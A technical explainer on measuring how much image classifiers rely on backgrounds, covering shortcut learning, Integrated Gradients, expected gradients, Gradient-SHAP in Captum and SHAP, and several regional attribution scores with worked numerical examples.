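# Measuring how much an image classifier relies on the background with Gradient-SHAP and other attribution maps

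## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cow" or "speed limit 50". Its developers usually want the label to depend on the object it names, but it often also depends on the surroundings, such as the pasture around a cow or the road behind a sign. This dependence is called background reliance. One way to measure it is to compute an attribution map, which divides the classifier's output among the image's pixels, and add up the output assigned to pixels outside the object. This gives a number for one image, or for the whole model when averaged over many images.

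### Scores, probabilities and gradients

Most current image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose constants a training procedure adjusts until the network gives the right labels on a large set of example images. The input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The output is one number per class, the logit, a raw score with no fixed scale. The class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

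P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k)

Here S(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. If a network with only two classes gives "cow" a logit of 6 and "sheep" a logit of 4, the probability of "cow" is 0.88. If the sheep logit drops to 1 while the cow logit stays at 6, the probability of "cow" rises to 0.99. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on visualising classifiers, used logits for this reason. A map that explains the logit and a map that explains the probability can differ for the same image.

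The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient for a pixel's red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. This estimate is accurate only near the original image, because the network is far from linear. For images I near the original, the logit is S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the list of all the gradients and b is a constant. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients.

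Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the pixels with large gradients need to change least to move the score most, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They used such maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error of 46.4%. The winning method, which unlike theirs was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The expectation was therefore useful but not reliable. In an audit for background reliance, the auditor already knows where the object is and uses the map to test the classifier, so a map that highlights other areas counts against the classifier.

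### Target region, background and shortcut

The target region is the pixels that belong to the labelled object. If there is no clear-cut object, it is the part of the image on which a sound decision should be based, such as the diseased patch in a chest X-ray. The background is every pixel outside the target region. This definition is purely spatial, so the background includes other objects, shadows and any marker that a hospital leaves on its scans.

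A mask records the division as a grid, with ones in the target region and zeros elsewhere. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) write the two parts of an image x with mask m as x ⊙ m and x ⊙ (1 − m), where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each product leaves one part unchanged and turns the other black.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier's developers want it to recognise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can find cows by detecting grass, but this fails when a cow is on a beach.

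The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial labelling service three photographs of cows, one on an Alpine pasture and two on beaches. The service labelled the pasture photograph "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for the other, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

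Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with wildlife cameras, each fixed at one spot. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from locations in its training data and 41% from new locations. Cropping the images to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at new locations after cropping, so the scenery outside the box explains at most part of the gap. Lighting also differs between locations.

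Shortcuts often involve the background, but a classifier can take one without using the background at all. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Using the background is not always a fault, since people do it too, particularly when the object is blurred.

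### Three questions about reliance

People who say that a classifier relies on the background may mean that its output changes when the background changes, that its accuracy falls when the background stops matching the label, or that the background carries information about the label.

A tester can observe a change in output for one model and one image by editing the image and comparing the logits. A fall in accuracy is measured for one model over a collection of images, and its size depends on which new backgrounds the tester chooses. Label information in the background is a property of the dataset and doesn't depend on any classifier.

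On some data, such as the widely used Waterbirds dataset, the answers agree. The background is informative, the network uses it, and accuracy falls on images that break the usual pattern. Waterbirds combines cut-out birds with scenes of land or water. In its training set, 3,498 of 3,682 landbirds appear on land and 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds appear on water, so classifying by the background alone would be right 95% of the time. Roder and Schweighofer trained an ordinary network on these images. It reached 93.6% accuracy overall but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. When they removed the 240 exceptions from the training data, accuracy on the worst combination dropped to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

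The answers differ in the experiments in *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). The experiments used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds clearly contain information about the label.

To test how the background affects ordinary networks, they pasted each object onto a background from its own class and then onto one from a random class. Both versions are cut and pasted, so comparing them largely cancels out the damage from editing. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet.

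Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on the random combinations from the start. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the object and treated the background differently, and on backgrounds alone it scored 15%, little better than guessing. The backgrounds of ordinary photographs were as informative as before, but this network had not learned to use them, which lowered its accuracy on unedited images. Inferring its reliance from the dataset would therefore have given the wrong answer.

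Changing the background can also change a classifier's output without reducing its accuracy. If the cow's logit is 9 on the pasture and 6 on the beach, while the logit for "sheep" is 4 on both, the score drops by a third but the label is still correct. The size of the measured effect also depends on the replacement background. Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard network predict the background's class. This figure is much higher than the average loss of accuracy on random backgrounds.

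Recent measurements show the same dependence in a wide range of networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on backgrounds ranging from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the unrelated backgrounds than on the closely related ones in the 35 models they tested. On average, accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, but it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings. They also removed the object from photographs and filled the gap. Six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

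### From one image to a figure for a model

An attribution map divides one output of one model, on one unedited image, among the image's pixels. It does not directly answer any of the questions above. Getting from the map to a statement about the model takes four steps.

1. The auditor takes an image with its mask and chooses the output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class or of the correct one.
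2. An attribution method gives each pixel a positive or negative number as an estimate of its contribution to that output. Gradient-SHAP, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes it, does this by averaging gradients at points between the image and a reference image, the baseline.
3. The auditor adds up the numbers inside and outside the target region and turns the two sums into a regional score. The background share, for instance, is the fraction of total attribution that falls outside. If the absolute values add up to 10 and 3 of that lies in the background, the share is 0.3. Signed or positive values would generally give another figure, so the auditor has to state which of them went into the sum.
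4. The auditor repeats this for many images and takes the average.

*ForAug* (2025) defines a typical measure, "foreground focus", as the object's share of the total importance divided by its share of the image area. A model's score is the mean over all test images. An object that fills a fifth of the image and receives half of the importance has a foreground focus of 2.5. A map that spreads its values evenly gives 1 whatever the object's size, so 1 is the chance level.

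An attribution score for background reliance is wanted because the alternatives have weaknesses. Ordinary test images tend to come from the same source as the training images, so the cows still stand on grass and a classifier that relies on the grass still gets the right answer. Swapping backgrounds can expose this reliance, but somebody has to cut out the objects and repair the scenes, and the edited images have flaws. An attribution score instead uses the model, the original image and a mask that separates the object from the background.

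Inspecting maps one by one is slow and selective. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) aims to move from "anecdotal inspection" of maps to a quantitative, automated audit. With object masks, a program can also rank images by how much of the map falls outside the object and show the suspicious ones first. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used such a ranking to find ships that models recognised by water and coasts, and birds that they recognised by twigs and branches.

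*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner et al., 2025), a study of traffic signs, describes how attribution is usually interpreted. Attribution on the object is taken as the mark of a "healthy classifier", while attribution on the background is taken to suggest that the model has learned accidental correlations. The paper adds that nobody had evaluated this systematically.

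*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for classes with few examples. On photographs with masks, the method raised the ratio of attribution inside the object to attribution outside it from 0.85 to 1.56, and accuracy from 78.4% to 83.2%. For a single image, those ratios would mean that 54% and 39% of the attribution falls on the background. Wan and colleagues call the result "direct evidence" that attention has shifted away from shortcuts. However, the method trains on the attribution maps themselves, pulling those of rare classes towards smoother and more concentrated ones, so the training objective itself partly favours a better ratio.

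Training a network to keep its attribution on the object can change its attribution maps without changing its behaviour much. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this kind of training on composite pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts. The share of attribution inside the garment rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and had a smaller effect on the maps.

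Not everyone agrees that a low background score is good. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) examined an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, to find the causes of its worst mistakes. For most classes, most of the attribution lay inside the box, and the paper concluded that the detector used the background too little.

The usual interpretation therefore needs testing, and experiments can check two of its predictions. A classifier that has learned a background shortcut should get a higher background score than one that has not, and a classifier with a low score should perform almost as well when the background changes.

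## How Gradient-SHAP assigns the prediction to pixels

Gradient-SHAP extends two older methods, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients, which deal with a weakness of the plain gradient.

In the formulas below, f is the output to explain, usually the logit of one class. The image x is a list of numbers x_1 to x_n, and ∂f/∂x_i is the gradient of f with respect to the i-th number.

### Where the plain gradient fails

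The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters, because many functions inside a network level off once their input is large enough. This is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a gradient map would assign the input an attribution of 0, even though lowering x from 2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the input value, also gives 0.

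The same thing can happen with a background. Suppose part of a network responds to grass and reaches its maximum when grass fills a third of the picture. In a photograph that is mostly grass, a slight change to any grass pixel does not change the logit for "cow". The gradient map would show little on the grass even if removing the grass would sharply lower the logit, and a background score computed from that map would be too low.

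### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by looking at the whole way from a baseline to the image. The baseline, written x′, is meant to contain no signal. For object recognition Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image. The method fades the image in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient over all stages of the fade, and multiplies the average by the amount the pixel changed:

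IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the stage of the fade. The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the full image at α = 1. At α = 0.3, it receives an image 30% of the way along a straight line from the baseline to the full image.

In the example, the baseline is x′ = 0 and the input is x = 2, so the point at stage α is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the rise in the output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

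A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced stages:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear.

### Completeness

The match between the attribution and the rise in output holds for any number of inputs. The attributions of all pixels add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline:

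Σ IG_i(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, follows from how a function changes along a path. In each small step of the fade, every pixel's value changes slightly, and the output changes by the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change in value. Integrated Gradients adds up these products separately for each pixel, so the pix
els' attributions sum to the total change in output. Completeness also holds for networks whose functions have sharp corners, as the example does at x = 1.

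Completeness gives attributions the same unit as the model's output f. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that the property "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". If f is a logit, a pixel with an attribution of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 logits of the difference from the baseline. An auditor can therefore add the attributions of several pixels and get a meaningful total. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. A background score adds attributions over two regions of an image in the same way.

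The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline. If the cow logit is 9 for the photograph and 2 for the black image, they add up to 7. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. They worked with outputs between 0 and 1 and found that a black image meets this condition. A logit has no natural zero, so an auditor who explains logits has to check the baseline's logit.

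Attributions can be negative. For example, a network that computes max(0, max(0, x_1) − 1 − max(0, x_2)) returns 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second, because the second input lowers the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions in a retina photograph and negative ones inside them, so even a small region can contain both signs.

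In a colour image, adding a pixel's red, green and blue attributions gives one number per pixel and leaves the total unchanged.

### Averaging over many baselines

Every attribution contains the factor x_i − x′_i. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets no attribution however strongly the network depends on it. A black cow or a dark road behind a traffic sign would be nearly invisible in the map.

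Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed to average Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the dataset. They called the method expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = E [ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ]

E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from a distribution D, here the training images, and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This average equals the Integrated Gradients formula averaged over all baselines, but it is much easier to estimate. A program repeatedly draws a baseline and a value of α, computes the expression in brackets, and averages the results.

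The total now refers to the average baseline:

Σ EG_i(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

In the example, let the baselines be 0 and 1, each with probability one half. Integrated Gradients gives 1 from baseline 0, as before, and 0 from baseline 1, because the function is flat from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, which equals f(2) minus the mean baseline output, 1 − (0 + 1)/2. The attribution has halved only because the baselines changed. For photographs, the choice of baselines can change both the total attribution and how it is divided between object and background.

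Erion and colleagues used 18 benchmarks with synthetic data to test how well several methods pick out the features that matter. Expected gradients scored highest on 17. Its lead over Integrated Gradients was small. On one benchmark, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67, the plain gradient 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. Following a path therefore improved the scores far more than using many baselines did, at least on these synthetic data, which have little in common with photographs.

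### The sampling procedure in Captum and SHAP

Gradient-SHAP is expected gradients estimated by random sampling, with optional noise on the image. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, implements it in six steps:

1. Make a copy of the image and add Gaussian noise to it, meaning a random number from a bell curve for every pixel value.
2. Draw one image at random from the baseline set.
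3. Draw one number α between 0 and 1 and compute the point that lies this far along the line from the baseline to the noisy copy.
4. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at that point.
5. Multiply the gradient, number by number, by the noisy copy minus the baseline.
6. Repeat with new random draws and average the results.

With K repetitions, the attribution of the i-th number is

A_i = (1/K) Σ (u_i − b_i) × ∂f(b + α(u − b)) / ∂x_i

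The sum runs over the repetitions. Each repetition uses a new random draw of the noisy copy u, the baseline b and the position α on the path between them. The same α applies to the whole image, so every pixel moves the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its value in the noisy copy.

In its source code, Captum adds the noise to the copies of the image before it calls the attribution step, so the noisy copy appears both in the point on the path and in the difference from the baseline. It adds no noise to the baseline. As a result, the attributions add up, on average, to the mean output for the noisy copies minus the mean output for the baselines, which can differ from f(x) − E[f(x′)]. In the example, take x = 1 with the baseline 0, and suppose for simplicity that the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5. The outputs for the two noisy copies are 1 and 0.5, so the expected total is 0.75,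 although f(1) − f(0) is 1.

By default, Captum sets the noise's standard deviation to zero, so its Gradient-SHAP is a plain sampling estimate of expected gradients. Captum can also skip the multiplication in step 5, but the result is an average gradient, which does not satisfy completeness.

The original implementation is GradientExplainer in SHAP, a library from the first author of the paper that introduced SHAP values. Its documentation calls the method expected gradients and the baseline set the "background dataset", a term unrelated to the background of an image. The noise setting, called local smoothing, is also zero by default. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* recommends it for smoother maps that better capture correlated regions of the image. The blog post *SHAP源码之GradientExplainer* reproduces the TensorFlow version of the code, which, like Captum, adds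 the noise first and then computes both the point and the difference from the noisy copy.

The two libraries differ most in the default number of repetitions, which is 5 in Captum and 200 in SHAP. Completeness holds for the average over infinitely many draws, but an average over a few draws can be far from satisfying it. In the example with baselines 0 and 1, the correct value is 0.5, but a single draw gives 2 with probability one quarter and otherwise 0. With Captum's default of five draws, all five give 0 in 24% of runs, the same result as the plain gradient. Captum reports the gap between the attributions' total and the difference in outputs only if the user requests it.

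### The Shapley value

The "SHAP" in the name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The players join one at a time in a random order. Each receives the amount by which the gain rises on joining, and the Shapley value is a player's average receipt over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

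Here n is the number of players, S is a group that does not include player i, |S| is its size and v(S) is the gain it achieves alone. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

When the rule is applied to a classifier, the players are the pixels. In the simplest version, the pixels in S take their values from the image, all others take theirs from the baseline, and v(S) is the classifier's output for the resulting image. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) works through the function (x_1 + x_2)³ with the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If x_1 changes from its baseline value first, the output rises from 0 to 125, and changing x_2 then adds 91. In the other order, x_2 adds 1 and x_1 adds 215. The averages are 170 for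 x_1 and 46 for x_2, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216, the function's output at (5, 1).

The results differ because the Shapley value switches each input from its baseline value to its final value in one jump, while Integrated Gradients moves all inputs together along a straight line. If each input instead changes in two equal steps, the Shapley values become 175 and 41, and with ten steps they are 179 and 37. As the steps shrink, they approach the Integrated Gradients values of 180 and 36. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out this limiting case in 1974 for games with infinitely many tiny players. Integrated Gradients applies their rule to a network, and expected gradients averages the result over baselines.

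The straight line has practical advantages for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players, so following one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients usually needs a few hundred at most. Switching pixels one at a time also produces pictures in which some pixels are black and others have their full colour. Such mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that they distort the attributions. A straight line from black passes only through darker versions of the same photograph.

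### In what sense the result is a SHAP value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values as Shapley values with a particular v(S): the average output over all inputs that agree with x on the features in S. In symbols this is E[f(z) | z_S], where z is a random input and z_S its values on S. For an image, this would require knowing how the remaining pixels vary once some are fixed, for example what usually surrounds a given patch of cow. Lundberg and Lee therefore offered two simplifications:

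E[f(z) | z_S] ≈ E[f(z_S, z_R)] ≈ f(z_S, E[z_R])

R is the set of remaining features. The first step assumes the features are independent, so the remaining pixels can come from any image in the dataset. The second assumes the model is linear, so one run on the average values can replace the average over many runs.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* gives similar assumptions, under which Gradient-SHAP attributions approximate SHAP values: the features are independent, and the explanation model is linear between the image and the baselines. For a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + c, with fixed weights w_i and a constant c, the gradient is w_i everywhere, so expected gradients gives w_i(x_i − E[x′_i]). Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula for the SHAP values of a linear model with independent features.

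Image classifiers meet neither condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and deep networks are far from linear. It is therefore safer to read a Gradient-SHAP map as an estimate of expected gradients than as a set of SHAP values in the original sense, since the completeness of expected gradients needs neither assumption.

This departure from the original definition is partly an advantage for measuring background reliance. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that SHAP values computed from the true averages can give attribution to features that the model never uses. In one example, the function depends only on y, but an unused feature x is large whenever y is large, and both receive attributions of 11.25. In another, a linear model of diabetes progression did not use seven of ten patient features, yet all seven received non-zero attributions. Because pasture and cows tend to appear together,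 a map of this kind could put attribution on grass that the classifier does not use. Expected gradients avoid this problem because the gradient for an unused pixel is zero at every point on every path. However, a pixel with zero attribution can still matter, as black pixels do with a black baseline.

### How far the axioms settle the matter

Proponents of these methods often justify them with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they saw no reliable experimental test. They considered measuring the percentage of attribution inside a box around the object, which is close to a background score, but objected that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction, as a leaf did in their picture of a butterfly. More generally, they could not separate the model's errors from those of the attribution method.

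Besides completeness, the axioms require that:

- an unused input gets zero;
- two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions;
- the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions;
- two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that meets them all. Erion and colleagues argue that expected gradients does too.

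*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of uniqueness results, cautions that each proof for Integrated Gradients "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". Averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and give different attributions. Take the smaller of two inputs, min(x_1, x_2), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, which is always the smaller one along the path. The Shapley value assigns one half to each. If the first input were the object and the second the background, the background share would be 0 by Integrated Gradients and 0.5 by the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method. Completeness cannot decide between them because it fixes only the total. The axioms also don't specify which baselines to use.

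### Kernel SHAP, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Studies of background reliance also use methods that build their maps differently, and three of them come up repeatedly.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP values, needs no gradients. On images it usually works with patches of pixels. It switches off many combinations of patches, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula with one number per patch. A combination that leaves s of the M patches on gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches out of M. With these weights, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all patches are on or all are off, so the formula must match the output exactly in both cases. Kernel SHAP maps are therefore signed and satisfy completeness, with the fully switched-off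 image as the reference.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across the image. Such a layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs. For each channel k, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid, which gives a weight a_k, and then combines the grids A_k:

map = max(0, Σ a_k A_k)

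The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maximum removes negative values, so the usual map is unsigned. In a university lecture, Lee (2022) calls this cut-off common practice, so some versions may keep the sign. Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, because it uses gradients only at the image itself and its values don't add up to any difference in output. An auditor can still compute what fraction of the map lies on the background, but this is a fraction of the map's brightness and can't be expressed in logits. The method also needs adapting for vision transformers, a newer type of network that doesn't end in convolutional layers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* took the values from a normalisation step in the last block and rearranged them into a grid.

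Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the shares reach the pixels. The basic version gives signed maps, while some variants keep only positive contributions. The method is designed so that the pixel values add up to the output, which is a form of completeness. Rules that add stabilising terms, or let constants in the network absorb part of the output, satisfy completeness only approximately. DeepLIFT is a related method that compares every unit with a reference value, and Lundberg and Lee treat layer-wise relevance propagation as the special case in which all the references are zero.

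Layer-wise relevance propagation also breaks one of the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues rewrote the two-input network that gave 1.5 and −0.5 above, changing its internal steps but not its output for any input. Integrated Gradients gave the same attributions for both versions, but layer-wise relevance propagation did not. A background score based on layer-wise relevance propagation can therefore differ between two classifiers that behave identically on every image.

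## Turning a pixel map into a score for the background

A Gradient-SHAP map of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 values, one per pixel after adding up the colour channels. A regional score uses the mask to reduce them to a single number. Researchers have defined several such scores, and their results can differ widely. For the same map, the background's share of the attribution is a fifth under one score and almost two thirds under another.

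### Splitting the output difference in two

Let A_p be the attribution of pixel p, T the target region and B the background. Write A_T for the sum of A_p over the target region and A_B for the sum over the background. Every pixel belongs to exactly one of the two regions, so completeness gives

A_T + A_B = f(x) − f(x′)

For Gradient-SHAP without added noise, f(x′) becomes the average output over the baseline set, and the equation holds apart from sampling error. If the cow logit is 9 for the photograph and 2 for the baseline, and the attributions of the cow's pixels add up to 5, those of the background pixels must add up to 2.

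Sums over regions are also steadier than single-pixel values. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) computed Integrated Gradients for the class "cat" on a picture of a cat and a dog. The map mixed positive and negative pixels, but the sum was positive in the box around the cat and negative in the box around the dog.

They also tested the method on artificial functions of two pixels. Each function equalled 1 when both pixels were 127 and took random values of at most 0.5 at the other points of a grid. A small change to either pixel from 127 lowers the output sharply, so both matter equally there. For some of these functions, Integrated Gradients still gave one pixel an attribution of zero. The two attributions had the correct sum, so a region containing both pixels would get the right score. But if one pixel belonged to the object and the other to the background, the background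 would get all of the attribution or none, depending on how the function behaves far from the image.

### Three versions of the background share

The most direct score is the signed background share, A_B / (A_T + A_B). It works well when both sums are positive, but it falls outside 0 to 100% when their signs differ. If the object adds 4 logits and the background removes 3, the total is 1 and the background share is −300%. If the background removes 5 instead, the total is −1 and the share is 500%. A few images with totals near zero can outweigh all the others in an average.

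Most studies therefore use non-negative values. The positive-only share drops all negative attributions, and the absolute share ignores the signs:

positive-only share = Σ_B max(A_p, 0) / Σ max(A_p, 0)

absolute share = Σ_B |A_p| / Σ |A_p|

The numerators sum over the background and the denominators over the whole image. Both shares always lie between 0 and 100%, but they are no longer fractions of the output difference.

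Non-negative values also make it possible to compare attribution methods, including those like Grad-CAM whose maps do not divide up an output difference. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) compared Grad-CAM with four other methods using a plain background share, which it calls context volume attribution. Its formula divides the background's sum by the sum over the whole image and does not specify how to treat signs. On a map without negative values, all three versions give the same result.

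In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested the attribution methods themselves. Their network answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. They made every map non-negative and calculated the fraction of its total that fell inside the mask, which they call Relevance Mass Accuracy. It equals one minus the background share.

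An image with ten pixels shows how far the versions can differ. Two pixels belong to the object and have attributions of 3 and 1. The eight background pixels have attributions of 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and 0. The attributions sum to 4 for the object and 1 for the background, so the output is 5 higher for this image than for the baseline.

- The signed share is 1/5, or 20%. This is the background's part of the net rise in the output.
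- The positive-only share is 4/8, or 50%. Half of the attribution that raises the output lies in the background.
- The absolute share is 7/11, or 64%. This is the background's part of all attribution, whether it raises or lowers the output.

The three shares differ only because of six background pixels, three with 1 and three with −1, which cancel in the signed sum. Without them, all three shares would be 20%. The map does not show whether these six values are noise or real influences in opposite directions, such as grass that raises the cow logit and a fence that lowers it. If they are noise, the positive-only and absolute shares overstate the background's role. If they are real, the signed share misses them, even though removing the fence would change the output. An auditor can at least make the cancellation visible by reporting A_T and A_B in logits next to the absolute share.

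### Dividing by area: the outside–inside ratio

A background usually has many more pixels than the object, so it can collect a large share from weak values. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, corrected for this by comparing averages per pixel:

μ = [Σ_B A_p / |B|] / [Σ_T A_p / |T|]

|B| and |T| are the numbers of pixels in the two regions. A high ratio is supposed to indicate that the classifier uses a lot of context, and a low one that it concentrates on the object. Bach and colleagues computed the ratio from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but it works with any attribution map.

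The ratio also depends on whether negative values are included. In the ten-pixel example, the signed values give (1/8) / (4/2), or 0.0625. Bach and colleagues introduce the ratio as a measure of positive relevance, although their formula does not exclude negative values. Setting negative values to zero and still dividing by all the pixels in each region gives (4/8) / (4/2), or 0.25, so an average background pixel has a quarter of the positive attribution of an average object pixel.

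*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, includes only pixels with positive values in both the sums and the divisors. This gives (4/4) / (4/2), or 0.5, which means that a supporting pixel in the background is on average half as strong as one on the object. This ratio does not reflect how many supporting pixels there are. If three of the four positive background pixels dropped to zero, it would still be 0.5, while the version over all pixels would fall from 0.25 to 0.0625.

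Both papers applied the ratio to Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs with 20 object classes and a box around each object. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear model. The older classifier generally had higher ratios, especially for boats and aeroplanes, where its maps highlighted water and sky. Its ratios were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues suggest this is because all three appear in street scenes, so the background does not help to tell them apart.

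Accuracy barely reflected this difference. For boats, the older model had an average precision of 71% and the network had 77%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. The network's ratios were relatively high for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These often appear in the same picture, so a chair next to a sofa counts as background when the class is "sofa".

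The two models' ratios are not fully comparable, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for them. For the older model, they spread each patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels, which blurs the map across the edges of the boxes and may have affected the model's ratios. However, a photograph of a shipwreck on land supports their interpretation. The older model labelled it "aeroplane", while the network's map still showed support for "boat" along the outline of the wreck.

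### Scores from ranks and signs

Relevance Rank Accuracy, which Arras and colleagues also introduced, uses only the order of the pixels. If the target region has K pixels, the score is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it:

Relevance Rank Accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ T| / K

In the example, K is 2. The highest value, 3, is on the object, but one object pixel and four background pixels tie for second place. The score is 1 or 0.5, depending on how the program breaks the tie. Exact ties are unusual in Gradient-SHAP maps but common with methods that give a whole patch of pixels the same value. Because the score depends only on how the pixels rank, weak attribution across the background has no effect on it as long as the K strongest pixels lie on the object.

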